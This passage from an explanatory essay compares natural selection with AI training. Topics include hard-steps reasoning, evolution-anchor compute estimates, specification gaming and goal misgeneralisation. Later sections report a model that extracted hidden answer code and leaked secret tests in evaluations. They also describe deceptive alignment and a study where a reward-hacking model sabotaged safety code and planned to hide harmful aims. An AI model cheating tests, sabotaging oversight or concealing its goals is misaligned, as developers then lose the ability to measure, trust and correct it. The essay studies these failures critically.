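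Design and selection make up for each other's weaknesses. If a protein has no activity and no single mutation gives it any, selection has nothing to improve. A designed protein with slight activity gives selection a starting point, and mutation and testing can then correct details the designer miscalculated.

### When blind search does better

Yudkowsky mocks a human planner who makes random changes to a strategy and waits 768 rounds of testing to adopt a 3% improvement. One of his readers replied that this could be worthwhile if each round took few enough resources. Another added that reasoning needs knowledge, so blind search may be the best option where knowledge is poor and hard to improve.

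Yudkowsky thought genetic algorithms could compete with people at adjusting a single shape to meet dozens of criteria, or at writing a few dozen lines of code with a clear measure of success. NASA's antenna is a good example of such a shape. He expected genetic algorithms to fail on anything larger because the number of possibilities grows exponentially. AlphaEvolve has improved programs much longer than a few dozen lines, but its mutations are not random.

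Using knowledge to choose variants can also exclude good ones. The software that Patsch and colleagues used predicts that W275A, one of the helpful mutations in HG3.17, makes the protein less stable. Their filter would have rejected it anywhere except in and around the active site, where they tested every mutation. Romera-Paredes and colleagues note a similar bias in language models, which learned from human-written code and tend to produce code like it. Random mutation of programs does not have this bias. Neither did the process that evolved Thompson's circuit, which used physical side effects that an engineer would have ignored.

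Making an informed source more random may not help. When Beck and colleagues randomly changed a language model's parameters, the best programs it produced were worse than those they got by asking the unchanged model again. They also used an evolution strategy to train the model during the search, which often raised the average score of its programs but lowered the best score. For discovery, a source that usually fails but occasionally produces something exceptional can be more useful than one that is reliably good.

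### Why informed search still needs a reliable test

Even a good source of proposals is often wrong, and language models can produce wrong answers that look plausible. FunSearch and AlphaEvolve can tolerate these errors because they run every program and discard the failures. Because AlphaEvolve depends on this testing, Novikov and colleagues limited it to tasks that a computer can score, which excludes tasks that need manual experiments. Like blind search, FunSearch works best when the score rewards partial success.

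A noisy test can select the wrong candidate. Gideoni and colleagues studied systems that design scaffolds for answering questions from a mathematics competition. A scaffold is a program that organises a series of calls to a language model. Each scaffold's score came from only about 100 answers. Every search method selected scaffolds whose scores fell by more than 10 percentage points on the following year's questions. Asking the model several times and taking the most common answer lost only about five points, and it beat all the selected scaffolds.

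The following year's questions were probably harder, but luck also played a part. Gideoni and colleagues' figures imply that asking each question three times gives a score with a standard deviation of about 2.2 points. If 50 scaffolds were equally good, the best score among them would be about five points too high. This overestimate grows as more candidates are tested, because one of them is more likely to get an unusually lucky score. They propose retesting the most promising fifth more thoroughly, which they estimate costs half as much as testing every scaffold to that standard.

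A test can also be precise and still reward the wrong thing. Beck and colleagues had to add checks to their scoring programs after observing reward hacking, in which a candidate gets a high score without properly solving the problem. In circle packing, allowing even a tiny overlap lets the circles be slightly too large. Beck and colleagues allowed no overlap when they scored their record, which beat the previous published one by about three parts in a billion.

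## What the evolution of human intelligence shows about producing intelligence

Natural selection produced the human brain without a plan. The roboticist Hans Moravec and the philosopher David Chalmers both took this as a reason to expect machines with human-level intelligence before long. Moravec compared intelligence with flight, since birds, bats and insects showed that heavier-than-air flight was possible before people managed it. Shulman and Bostrom (2012), in *How Hard is Artificial Intelligence?*, quote Chalmers's version, whose premises are that evolution produced human intelligence by mechanical means and that if evolution can do that, people probably can too.

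The second premise combines two claims. The first is that human intelligence was not extremely hard for evolution to produce. The second is that engineers can produce whatever was not extremely hard for evolution. Engineers can plan ahead and change several parts at once, which supports the second claim, but the designed enzymes that needed rounds of blind mutation to work well are a reason not to take it for granted. Shulman and Bostrom point out that the second claim needs evidence from outside evolution, and that anyone confident enough in engineers would not need the evolutionary argument.

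### Why our own existence is weak evidence

We can't infer that human-level intelligence evolves easily just because it evolved on Earth. Whether it evolves on most planets with life or on only one in 10^1000 of them, everyone who asks how hard it was to evolve lives on a planet where it did. Shulman and Bostrom call this an observation selection effect.

Philosophers disagree about how to reason in such cases. In one thought experiment, God tosses a fair coin and creates ten people if it lands heads or 1,000 if it lands tails, each in a numbered room. You learn that you are in one of the first ten rooms. Under the Self-Sampling Assumption, you should reason as if you were picked at random from everyone who exists. You were certain to be in the first ten rooms if the coin landed heads, but had only a 1% chance if it landed tails, so the probability of heads is 100/101. Under the Self-Indication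 Assumption, you should also treat your existence as evidence that more people exist. This makes tails 100 times as likely as heads before you learn where you are, and learning that you are in one of the first ten rooms makes the odds even again.

The two assumptions give very different answers about how easily intelligence evolves. If we reason as though we were picked at random from all intelligent beings, our existence doesn't favour either scenario. If we treat our existence as evidence that there are more observers, it favours easily evolved intelligence by a factor of about 10^1000, enough to outweigh almost any contrary biological evidence. This second assumption also implies that if there is any chance at all that the world contains infinitely many observers like us, we should be certain that it does. It is hard to trust a principle that settles factual questions with so little observation,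 so the biological evidence is worth assessing without it.

### Crows, octopuses and elephants

Intelligent beings will always find that each innovation their intelligence required happened at least once among their ancestors, however improbable it was. This selection effect gives them no reason to expect that the innovation also happened in other lineages, so if it did, that is evidence that it was not extremely improbable.

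The last common ancestor of humans and octopuses lived at least 560 million years ago and was a tiny wormlike animal with a very simple nervous system. Octopuses have since evolved large nervous systems, good memories and tool use. Crows, whose ancestors separated from ours about 300 million years ago, also use tools. One named Betty bent a straight wire into a hook to lift a bucket of food out of a tube, without training. Elephants, whose ancestors separated from ours about 100 million years ago, evolved comparable abilities.

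In *The Cosmic Zoo*, Bains and Schulze-Makuch (2016) apply the same test to the whole history of life. An innovation that depended on an extremely unlikely event should not happen twice, yet image-forming vision has evolved at least ten times. They conclude that most of the steps to complex life are likely once life exists, but they can't say how likely life was to begin.

In slides, Shulman lists three possible explanations for why clever animals exist. Human-level intelligence may evolve fairly easily, the step from a crow's or chimpanzee's intelligence to ours may be very hard, or the common ancestor's nervous system may, by great luck, have been unusually easy to extend. Eyes show how such luck could go unnoticed. Humans, octopuses and flies have very different eyes, but all use light-sensitive proteins called opsins and some of the same control genes, inherited from their common ancestor.

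No other living species has reached human-level intelligence, but this is weak evidence that the last step from animal to human intelligence was hard. The first species to reach that level may prevent others from following, as humans may have done to the Neanderthals. Other animals may also be further from general intelligence than their abilities suggest. A chess program plays better than any person, but nobody can turn it into a general intelligence by making small improvements, and an octopus's brain could have similar limits. The evidence from other species is therefore strongest for the stretch from simple nervous systems to crow-like abilities.

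### Carter's hard steps

In 1983 the physicist Brandon Carter argued from the timing of human evolution that intelligent life is rare. Mills, Macalady and colleagues (2024) set out his reasoning in *A reassessment of the "hard-steps" model for the evolution of intelligent life*. Humans appeared about 4.5 billion years after the Earth formed, and Carter expected the Sun to last about 10 billion years in all. He saw no connection between the Sun's lifespan and the time that evolution typically needs to produce intelligence. If evolution typically needs much less time than the Sun provides, we should have appeared on a much younger Earth. If it needs about the same time, that is an unexplained coincidence. Carter thought the best explanation was that it typically needs far longer, so that most planets never produce intelligence and the few that do usually take a large part of their star's lifetime.

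He proposed that our evolution had to pass through one or more hard steps, each unlikely to happen in the time available. If n such steps have to happen in order, and each has a small constant chance per year, the probability of completing them all by time t is proportional to tⁿ. Among planets that succeed within a habitable period T, the proportion that have done so by time t is therefore

$$\left(\frac{t}{T}\right)^n$$

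With t/T at about a half, only one successful planet in eight would finish three hard steps as early as the Earth did, so Carter settled on one or two. Later estimates put the Earth's remaining habitable time at only about a billion years, which raises t/T to about 0.8. At that ratio, 33% of successful planets would finish five steps as early as the Earth did, and 21% would finish seven. Carter revised his count in *Five or six step scenario for evolution?* (2007).

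The timing of evolutionary steps tells us much more about how many were hard than about how hard they were. The economist Robin Hanson illustrated this with a person who has an hour to pick five locks, which take between 0.01 and 100 hours each on average. In the rare runs where all five open in time, the hard locks take about 0.2 or 0.3 hours each. This would still be true if one of the hard locks took a million years on average. A single step towards human intelligence could therefore have been extremely unlikely without leaving any sign in the timing.

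The model limits how many hard steps could have happened in a short period. Given the date of the last one, the others should be scattered at random over the time before it. If the evolution of humans was the last of five hard steps, the chance that any of the other four happened in the roughly six million years since our ancestors split from those of chimpanzees is about 0.5%. So there was probably at most one hard step in that period, however hard it was.

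### The case against hard steps

Mills and colleagues examine the five steps people propose most often: the origin of life, photosynthesis that releases oxygen, complex cells with a nucleus, animals, and humans. The average gap between them is 0.84 billion years, and the longest gap is only two or three times the shortest. These gaps fit Carter's model well, in which five hard steps in a habitable period of 5.5 billion years should be about 0.9 billion years apart on average, with a similar amount of time left at the end.

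Each step also seems to have happened only once, which is the main reason for thinking the steps improbable. Mills and colleagues suggest that an innovation might instead appear only once because the first lineage to acquire it occupies all the available niches, or changes the environment so that no other lineage can repeat it. Early photosynthesis, for example, filled the air with oxygen, which destroyed the conditions in which life had begun. Bains and Schulze-Makuch call this "pulling up the ladder".

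Other lineages may also have acquired the same innovation and died out. Plants and algae descend from a cell that took in a photosynthetic bacterium more than a billion years ago. Biologists long treated this as a unique event, but an amoeba called *Paulinella* did something very similar about 100 million years ago. We know of only three photosynthetic species of *Paulinella*, compared with more than 500,000 species of land plants. If those three had died out a billion years ago, we would probably never have known about them.

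The timing of our arrival may also have an environmental cause. People living at the highest altitudes survive on air with a little over half the oxygen found at sea level. The atmosphere did not reliably contain that much until about 400 million years ago, so humans could not have lived here long-term for the first 91% of the Earth's history. Complex cells and animals also needed oxygen, although much less. Carter had said it was hard to think of a reason why our arrival should have been greatly delayed, but the lack of oxygen is a good one.

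Mills and colleagues present this as an alternative to hard steps and don't claim to have disproved them. Oxygen can't explain when life or photosynthesis began. The rise of oxygen may also have been unlikely, in which case the hard steps would be geological instead of biological. Slow changes on Earth explain why humans arrived late, but they don't clearly explain why the delay took up so much of the planet's habitable period. Observations of other planets could help, because if photosynthesis and the rise of oxygen are probable, many Earth-like planets with life should have oxygen-rich air.

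Much of this dispute matters more for alien life than for artificial intelligence. Engineers have electricity and don't need to reinvent the cell, so the argument for AI could still hold even if the origin of life was a one-in-10^1000 fluke. The argument depends on how hard it is to evolve brains, and the repeated evolution of clever animals is most useful as evidence on that question.

### The cost of repeating evolution

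An engineer could in principle produce intelligence by running evolution again on a computer. Shulman and Bostrom estimated what this would take. They started with 10^19 insects at 100,000 neurons each and multiplied by ten to include other animals, which gives 10^25 neurons. To simulate them for a billion years in a single year, a computer would need to perform between 10^31 and 10^44 operations per second, depending on how detailed each neuron has to be. Over the whole year, that comes to between about 3 × 10^38 and 3 × 10^51 operations. (The assumptions they list seem to give a lower end a thousand times higher.)

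Cotra (2020) made a similar estimate in *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors*, a report on when AI would transform the economy. She assumed that the typical animal over the history of nervous systems was about as simple as a nematode worm, and that a nematode performs 10,000 operations per second. With 10^21 such animals alive at any time for 10^16 seconds, the total is about 10^41 operations.

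Epoch AI's *Grokking Bioanchors* explains that Cotra treated the brain as a proof of concept, so the computation that "trained" it should be enough to train a machine. But a brain's training could mean all of evolution or only one person's lifetime, and the amount of computation differs enormously between the two. In September 2025, Epoch AI estimated how much computation went into training xAI's Grok 4, and its estimate was the largest published for any model at that time.

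| What the computation covers | Operations |
|---|---|
| One human brain from birth to age 32 (Cotra) | 10^24 |
| Training Grok 4 (Epoch's estimate) | 5 × 10^26 |
| All animal brains since the first neurons (Cotra) | 10^41 |

Training Grok 4 therefore took about 500 times as much computation as a human brain performs in 32 years, but evolution took about 200 trillion times as much as Grok 4. According to Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, the computation available for training has grown about 3.6-fold a year, and better algorithms have made it about three times as effective each year. Nobody knows whether growth that fast can last, but if it does, closing the gap would take about 26 years with computation alone, or 14 years if better algorithms count too.

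Engineers would probably not need to match the total computation evolution used. Natural selection does not specifically favour intelligence, and much of it acted on other traits, such as immune defences and parasites' ways of evading them. Large brains also use a lot of energy and take a long time to mature, so selection often worked against them. Cotra adds that natural populations were probably far larger than an efficient search would need, and that an animal's number of offspring is a noisy measure of its abilities. Shulman and Bostrom say they can't tell whether avoiding this waste would reduce the computation needed by five orders of magnitude or by 25.

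Other considerations raise the estimate. Nuño Sempere's forum post *A concern about the “evolutionary anchor” of Ajeya Cotra’s report* and the discussion of it question whether 10^41 is really an upper limit, because simulating a world for the animals to live in could take far more computing resources than storing text for a model to read. Shulman and Bostrom doubt that the world would have to be very realistic, since an artificial environment could test reasoning more directly than nature did. The estimate also depends on how lucky evolution was. If only one planet in a million with simple nervous systems goes on to produce human-level intelligence, a faithful repeat would need about a million attempts, or 10^47 operations. Ahuja and Schmidt (2023), in *Revisiting the Evolution Anchor in the Biological Anchors Report*, suggest a much smaller change on thermodynamic grounds, from 10^41 to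 1.79 × 10^40.

The gap in computation between Grok 4 and evolution is good evidence that useful AI does not require repeating evolution. AI systems can already do many tasks that take people hours (Astral Codex Ten, 2026). But the gap doesn't show that producing intelligence from nothing takes little computation. Language models learn from text written by people, whose brains evolved and whose knowledge accumulated over many generations. The 5 × 10^26 operations used to train Grok 4 don't include everything that went into producing that text. The comparison therefore shows how much computation a search can save by starting from the results of an earlier one, but not how much a more capable system would need.

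### Whether AI will leap ahead as humans did

People also use human evolution to predict how suddenly AI might improve. Genetic evolution took hundreds of millions of years to produce the human brain, and human culture then transformed the world in a tiny fraction of that time. Some researchers expect AI training to follow the same pattern. Gradient descent would slowly build a system that can learn for itself, and that system would then improve far faster than gradient descent could improve it. They call this jump the "sharp left turn", and they worry that methods for keeping AI safe would fail when it happened.

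Pope (2023), in *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn*, argues that the leap in human abilities had a cause that AI training does not share. Animals learn throughout their lives, but most of what they learn is lost when they die. If a brain updates itself twice a second, it makes about 1.2 billion updates in a 20-year generation, while selection changes the genes only slightly. Humans began to pass on some of their learning through culture. Even if only one part in 10,000 survives each generation, culture would accumulate information about 100,000 times faster than genes do. On this view, the leap did not need a sudden improvement in the brain, because brains were already learning quickly before culture preserved what they learned.

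Pope argues that AI developers do not waste learning on this scale. The best way known to get ability from a fixed amount of training computation is to train one large model rather than millions of much smaller ones. He also doubts that OpenAI used as much computation to tune GPT-4's design as it did for the final training run. So there is no obvious waste of learning that developers could eliminate to make progress suddenly 100,000 times faster.

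*Response to Quintin Pope's Evolution Provides No Evidence* objects to Pope's further claim that forecasters should stop using evolution as evidence. It argues that understanding why one leap happened does not make that leap irrelevant, and that the same standard would rule out most historical comparisons. The objection is fair, but it does not refute Pope's explanation of the human leap.

But his contrast between humans and other animals is too sharp. Shulman and Bostrom mention that wild crows pass on patterns of tool use, so some animals also have a form of culture. Animal culture has not accumulated as ours has, possibly because a modest improvement in humans' ability to learn from others made a very large difference. AI systems could have a similar bottleneck. A language model's parameters usually stay fixed while people use it, so what it works out in one conversation is lost unless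 someone saves it. A better way to retain and share such discoveries might speed up progress considerably, though we can't infer from human evolution by how much.

Pope thinks AI could still advance very quickly by other routes. AI systems could help with AI research, so that each improvement speeds up the next, or they could collect their own training data to learn new skills. He expects either process to be less abrupt than the rise of human culture, and points out that researchers can study both in existing systems.

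## Optimisers that do not represent their goal

If human intelligence had never evolved, natural selection would have had no mechanism for detecting this as a mistake. An optimiser like this keeps whatever scores well, even when the score no longer tracks what anyone wanted. The systems it produces also may not pursue what it rewarded. This is a separate problem, because it can occur even when the score perfectly measures what people want.

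### Gene variants that harm their carriers

Selection favours gene variants that leave more copies of themselves. Most do this by helping the body that carries them, but some spread at its expense. One example is the t haplotype, a block of linked genes in house mice. A male with one copy often passes it to 90% or more of his offspring, instead of the usual half, because it disables the sperm that lack it. Many versions of the t haplotype kill embryos that inherit two copies.

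Suppose male mice that carry a gene variant pass it to 95% of their offspring, and female carriers pass it to the usual 50%. In a population of constant size, each mouse has two surviving offspring on average. While the variant is rare, male carriers leave an average of 1.9 carriers and female carriers leave 1, for an overall average of 1.45. The number of carriers grows by 45% a generation, even though the variant doesn't benefit the mice. It would still grow by 16% a generation if carriers had a fifth fewer offspring.

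Growth slows once carriers often mate with one another, because nearly half of their embryos inherit two copies. If two copies are always fatal and males pass the variant on with probability m, the proportion of adults with one copy settles at

$$H = 1 - \sqrt{\frac{1}{m} - 1}$$

With m = 0.95, 77% of adults carry the variant and 28% of all embryos die each generation. In the model, selection keeps the variant common indefinitely, even though every mouse would have healthier litters without it. Wild mice carry the t haplotype much less often than in the model, so other forces must keep it rarer. In 1967 the biologist William Hamilton calculated that a Y chromosome that gave its carriers only sons could even spread until the population ran out of females and died out.

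### Selecting whole populations of beetles

In the 1960s some biologists thought that animals limit their own breeding for the good of the group, because groups that exhaust their food die out. *Group selections among laboratory populations of Tribolium* (Wade, 1976) tested the effects of selection between groups. Wade kept many separate populations of a flour beetle and selected among them every 37 days. In one treatment he favoured the populations with the most adults, and in another those with the fewest. Other populations served as a control, to show the effects of selection between individual beetles without his intervention.

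Population size responded in both directions. Wade later found that the small populations stayed small partly because their beetles ate more of the eggs and young of their own species. Selection can act on this cannibalism, since strains of a related flour beetle have kept different rates of it for more than two decades without anyone selecting for the difference.

Wade's criterion counted only adults, and a population can have fewer adults either because its beetles lay fewer eggs or because they eat each other's eggs. A person who wanted smaller populations might have pictured the first. But a beetle that lays fewer eggs leaves fewer descendants than its neighbours in the same container, whereas one that eats its neighbours' eggs gets a meal and removes competitors.

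Selection between groups can also produce cooperation. In the 1990s the geneticist William Muir selected hens by the performance of their whole cage instead of by how many eggs each hen laid. A hen that pecks her cage-mates to death may lay well, but she lowers the cage's total. Within a few generations, yearly mortality in the cages fell from 68% to about 9%. The hens became peaceful because violence lowered the measure Muir selected on, whereas cannibalism improved the measure used for Wade's small populations.

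### Programs that passed the test

Engineers who run evolutionary algorithms choose the scoring rule themselves and still get results they didn't want. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune and colleagues, 2018) collects 32 first-hand accounts of surprises, many of this kind.

Peter Krcah bred simulated creatures to jump. He first scored them by the greatest height their centre of gravity reached, and some evolved into tall towers that never moved. He then changed the score to the greatest height reached by whichever block had started closest to the ground. This time the search found a creature with a heavy head on a long thin pole. It kicked its foot off the ground and toppled head first, which swung the foot high into the air. Some of these creatures scored nearly ten times as well as before without jumping.

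GenProg repairs faulty programs by evolving them, and scores each candidate by how many tests it passes. For a broken sorting program, the tests checked whether the numbers in the output were in order. GenProg evolved a program that always returned an empty list, which passed because it contained nothing out of order. In another project, the score depended on how closely a program's output matched the correct answers, which the researchers had stored in text files. One candidate deleted the files, and the test then gave every candidate a perfect score because it had nothing to compare their output with.

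A blind search is likely to find such loopholes if they are easier to reach than real solutions. There are many ways to make a program return nothing, but few ways to repair its sorting. If changes that exploit the test are 100 times as common as changes that fix the fault, and both earn full marks, the search will find an exploit first 99% of the time. Common RNA shapes have the same advantage over rare ones.

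Testing for a fault and removing the candidates that have it can make the fault harder to detect. Charles Ofria wanted to stop his self-copying programs from evolving to copy faster. Whenever a mutation occurred, his system measured the mutant's copying rate in a separate test environment and deleted the mutant if it copied faster than its parent. Copying rates rose anyway, because the test always used the same inputs and the programs had evolved to stop copying when they received those inputs.

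Ofria then gave the test the same random mix of inputs as the normal environment. The programs evolved to perform only some of the time the tasks that sped up their copying. A program that did a task half the time had a 50% chance of getting through the test, after which it could outcopy its competitors. None of the programs represented that they were being tested. Ofria had deleted the ones that looked fast in the test, so those that remained either were slow or happened to look slow when tested. He eventually solved the problem by tracking copying rates along each lineage and removing any program that would have outcopied its ancestors.

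These stories can't show how often such failures happen, because Lehman and colleagues asked for surprising anecdotes and chose the best of 90 submissions. They also report that better tests and a few prohibitions eventually led GenProg to repair programs properly. Whether a result counts as an exploit depends on what the designer wanted. Thompson's circuit relied on the quirks of one piece of silicon, but it was a success for anyone who needed it to work only on that chip.

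### Cheating by language models

Developers train language models partly by reinforcement learning, and for programming tasks the score often comes from automated tests like GenProg's. If the tests have flaws, a model can learn reward hacking, also called specification gaming.

Cheating makes a model's abilities hard to measure. METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models, ran into this problem in June when it tried to estimate the time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. A model's time horizon is the length of task it completes half the time, measured by how long a skilled person needs. On METR's standard test setup, GPT-5.6 Sol had the highest rate of detected cheating of any public model so far. In one task it extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. In others it submitted intermediate work containing hidden code that revealed what the secret tests would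 check.

The estimate depends almost entirely on how one counts these attempts:

| Treatment of cheating attempts | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave them out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count them as successes | More than 270 hours | Not given |

METR does not consider any of these figures a robust measurement. Counting cheating as failure probably underestimates the model, since it might have solved some of those tasks honestly. Counting it as success assumes that finding the answer key is as hard as doing the work. Leaving the attempts out removes all the data for several of the longest tasks, which are the most informative. METR adds that the wording of the instructions can affect how often a model cheats. (OpenAI had the right to review the post before publication, although METR says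 this did not change its conclusions.)

GenProg found the empty list by trying random changes. A language model can read the instructions, infer that hidden tests exist, and write code to expose them. It can search for loopholes with the same knowledge and reasoning it uses to search for solutions, so making it more capable improves both searches.

A loophole and a strong incentive do not always lead to cheating. EleutherAI's *Investigating reward hacking* trained models on programming tasks with a deliberately flawed checker and compared its scores with those of a sound one. The gap between the two scores grew about five times more slowly than the models' ability to earn rewards, and part of it came from honest attempts with bugs that the flawed checker missed. No training run within the project's budget produced high rates of cheating, so frequent cheating may depend on larger models, longer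 training or easier loopholes.

### Why organisms do not pursue fitness

All the failures so far come from a score that rewarded the wrong thing, but selection can also produce optimisers that don't pursue what it rewarded. For example, selection rewarded our ancestors for leaving copies of their genes, but very few people try to leave as many copies as possible.

Tooby and Cosmides wrote, "Individual organisms are best thought of as adaptation-executers rather than as fitness-maximizers." Yudkowsky's *Adaptation-Executers, not Fitness-Maximizers* (2007) starts from this claim and explains it using the taste for sugar. When calories were scarce, people who liked sugar and fat left more descendants, so their taste buds became universal. Calories are now plentiful in rich countries, but taste buds still work the same way. LessWrong Wiki's *Adaptation executors* points out that if taste buds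 adjusted to maximise fitness, people who ate too many calories and too few vitamins would start to find lettuce delicious and cheeseburgers disgusting.

Contraception is a more direct example. For nearly all of our ancestors, sex led to children, so a desire for sex was enough to produce them. Contraception lets people satisfy that desire without having children, and many knowingly choose to. *Are humans misaligned with evolution?* quotes Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, who observes that our ape ancestors could not have reasoned about genetic fitness, and that when people became able to, they invented condoms rather than beginning to eat and have sex for the sake of their genes.

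Astral Codex Ten's *Willpower, Human and Machine* describes how selection fixed the behaviour itself in simple organisms, such as growing towards light, but gave more complex animals drives like hunger and lust. Each animal worked out how to satisfy these drives in its own surroundings, so a hungry person can learn to open a refrigerator even though no gene specifies how. A drive to spread one's genes would have been useless to an animal with no idea what genes were. As long as food was scarce and sex led to children, hunger and lust spread genes almost as well as such a drive would have. Selection could not favour one motive over another when both led to the same number of offspring.

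### From human goals to AI goals

In 2019 Evan Hubinger and four colleagues applied this reasoning to neural networks in *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems*. They used the term mesa-optimiser for a network that has learned to search through possible plans for one that achieves some objective, and base optimiser for the process that trained it, usually gradient descent. In the comparison with evolution, natural selection is the base optimiser and a person is the mesa-optimiser.

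Gradient descent adjusts a network according to its behaviour in training. If two objectives would lead to the same behaviour on every training example, networks with either objective have the same error, so the error doesn't determine which objective a network learns. That depends on other things, such as which objective is easier to represent or which one the network happened to learn first. The difference becomes visible only in a situation where the two objectives lead to different actions.

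Lauro Langosco and colleagues demonstrated a simple version in 2022. They trained agents to play a video game that rewarded them for reaching a coin at the far right end of each level. When they moved the coin elsewhere, the agents often ran past it to the end of the level. The reward had always been for the coin, but in training, going right had always led to it. Placing the coin at random in a small percentage of the training levels made the mistake much less common.

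Researchers call this goal misgeneralisation. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) treats it as closely related to reward hacking, but the remedies differ. A better score would have fixed Krcah's jumping creatures, whereas Langosco's agents needed more varied training. The experiment doesn't show that the agents were mesa-optimisers, since they may only have learned a habit of moving right.

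Hubinger and colleagues also described a more worrying possibility, which they called deceptive alignment. A network with a different objective might understand that it is in training and behave as its developers want so that they don't change it. It would then behave well only as long as it expected doing so to serve its own objective.

The comparison with evolution is central to Yudkowsky and Soares's *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), which argues against building superhuman AI. The book uses it to warn that developers who keep selecting AIs that respond in a friendly way may not get friendly AIs, although AI Frontiers' *Summary of “If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies”* explains that this expectation seems natural. Evolution selected for the spread of genes and produced creatures that want sweet food and sex. Training that rewards helpfulness might likewise produce a system that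 wants something that merely accompanied helpfulness in training. With enough power, the system could get that thing without helping anyone, just as people use artificial sweeteners and contraception to enjoy sweetness and sex without helping their genes spread.

### Whether humans failed evolution's test

In *A lot of people want kids*, a page on the book's website, Yudkowsky and Soares argue that wanting children is different from wanting to spread one's genes. Many people do want children, which looks like at least a partial success for selection. But sperm banks have to pay their donors, although a man who wanted to spread his genes would pay the bank, and most tyrants have not used their power to father thousands of children. Yudkowsky and Soares also imagine a future treatment that replaces all the DNA in a child's cells with other molecular machinery and makes the child immune to disease.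 They expect that most parents would eventually accept it if it were safe and cheap, because parents love their children and not their children's DNA.

This is a good argument that people don't value genetic fitness for its own sake, but its implications for AI are less clear. Developers want an AI to care about people, and a parent's love is a reasonable model of that care. If an AI cared about people as most parents care about their children, its indifference to its training score would not matter much. Yudkowsky and Soares would reply that training is more likely to make an AI value something that resembles human welfare, and that a powerful AI would find better ways to obtain that substitute. That may be right, but the example of human parents doesn't establish it.

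Others, such as Jacob Cannell in *Evolution Solved Alignment (what sharp left turn?)*, argue that evolution succeeded. There are now about eight billion people, far more than before farming or modern medicine, so human genes have done extremely well by the standard of natural selection. This did not require people to want to spread their genes.

The two sides largely describe different facts. Cannell is talking about how many copies exist, while Soares is talking about what people would do with more power over their own reproduction. Birth rates have fallen in most countries as people have gained that power. Anyone who cares only about the results so far can call evolution a success. Someone worried about an AI much more capable than its trainers has more reason to look at what happens as abilities grow.

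Selection may also correct the mismatch eventually. Discover's *Man still evolves* points out that some people have no children and others have many, and selection can act on any heritable part of this difference. Any genes that make people want large families should become more common. But the contraceptive pill has been available for only about three generations. In that time, even a variant that increased its carriers' offspring by 10% would have raised the odds of a person carrying it by only a third. Because selection corrects the mismatch so slowly, it is a poor guide to an optimiser whose operators can intervene within days.

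### How training differs from evolution

Pope also rejects evolution as evidence about AI goals. Evolution shapes brains only indirectly, by selecting genomes that set up their reward circuits, and each brain then learns from scratch. Pope therefore treats ancient and modern humans as separate training runs of the same kind of learner in different environments. People usually describe humans instead as one system that evolution trained in the ancestral environment and then deployed in the modern one.

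On this view, someone loves ice cream because it triggered their reward circuits and they learned to want it, not because they failed to apply an old goal in a new environment. The corresponding mistake in AI would be to reward a system for the wrong thing, so that it learned to want that thing. This is a real danger, but it comes from a badly chosen reward. It doesn't show that a system trained on a good reward will come to want something else.

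The genome also has very little control over what a brain learns. An adult brain has roughly 10^14 connections, or about 17,000 for every bit that the genome can hold. Evolution had to influence human goals through crude signals such as sweetness and pain. Gradient descent, by contrast, adjusts the network's own parameters, including any that represent its goals. According to Pope, a developer who wanted to repeat evolution's failure would have to build a learner whose reward did not include human values, give it billions of times more optimisation than the outer process, and let it run without supervision.

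Some readers have objected that alignment is about how a system behaves in new situations, not how finely its trainer can adjust it. Langosco's agents support this, because gradient descent could change every parameter, yet the trained agents still ran past the coin. Others have asked whether models that reason at length before answering come closer to Pope's conditions, since they do much of their problem-solving outside training. The resemblance is only partial, because these models start with a great deal of knowledge about human values from their training text, and their developers can usually read their reasoning.

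Developers also know what they want, so they can notice when they are not getting it. The AI researcher Paul Christiano suggested in 2022 that animal breeding is a better comparison for AI training than natural selection. If people had bred humans for friendliness, checking the results and adjusting as they went, he thinks the humans would quite likely be friendly across the range of abilities people have today. He expects such breeding to fail only far beyond that range. This is a plausible guess that nobody has tested, but it shows how much the evolutionary argument depends on the process being unsupervised.

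Developers can also intervene in the learning itself, and natural selection can't do anything comparable. Deng, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Directional Alignment Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning for Language Models*, found that a model's parameters changed direction much more in training runs where it learned to cheat than in clean ones. They then restricted each update to directions typical of a clean run. In tests on mathematical reasoning, this preserved more of the model's ability and delayed the cheating, but did not prevent it.

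Ofria's programs illustrate a weakness of inspection. If developers change a model whenever they catch it misbehaving, training rewards both good behaviour and misbehaviour that escapes notice. METR found it reassuring that GPT-5.6 Sol's faults were so obvious, because a company that detects those would probably detect worse ones too. It would worry more about a future model with far fewer visible faults, which might have learned to hide its faults. It therefore commends OpenAI for not training against the model's written reasoning, because such training would push the model to conceal its intentions.

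A more general objection is that evolution is only one case. *The Evolution Argument Sucks*, whose author partly agrees with the conclusion, compares the argument to predicting that the next war will kill fewer than a million people because most wars do. That prediction is reliable only if the next war resembles earlier ones, and the evolutionary argument doesn't address the equivalent question of whether gradient descent resembles evolution. Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025) complain that Yudkowsky and Soares rely on parables and analogies where one would expect evidence. They are not neutral, since they run an AI company and acknowledge that critics accuse them of endangering the world, but their complaint is fair when applied to the evolutionary argument. The human case proves that an optimiser can produce capable agents that don't share its criterion, but it can't establish how often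 gradient descent does so, or under what conditions.

### Evidence from trained models

In November 2025 Anthropic published a study, led by Monte MacDiarmid, of whether learning to cheat on programming tasks changes how a model behaves elsewhere. The researchers gave a pretrained model information about ways to cheat, such as making a program exit early so that the tests appear to pass. They then used reinforcement learning to train it on programming environments from Anthropic's own training that they knew to be vulnerable to cheating.

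The model learned to cheat, as expected. At the same point in training, it became worse on tests of behaviour that nobody had rewarded. When asked to work on the code for an AI safety project, it tried to sabotage the work in 12% of attempts, in ways that would have made cheating harder to detect. When asked about its goals, it reasoned in half of its responses about how to hide harmful aims behind a friendly answer. Ordinary safety training on chat-like conversations made the model behave well in similar conversations, but much of the bad behaviour remained in longer tasks.

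The researchers then changed the training instructions to tell the model that cheating was acceptable in this setting, while the tests rewarded the same actions as before. The model still cheated more than 99% of the time, but its wider misbehaviour fell by 75% to 90%. The likely explanation is that text written by people associates cheating with dishonest characters, so a model that learns to cheat also becomes more like such a character in other ways. Cheating with permission doesn't imply dishonesty, so learning to do it would affect the model's other behaviour less.

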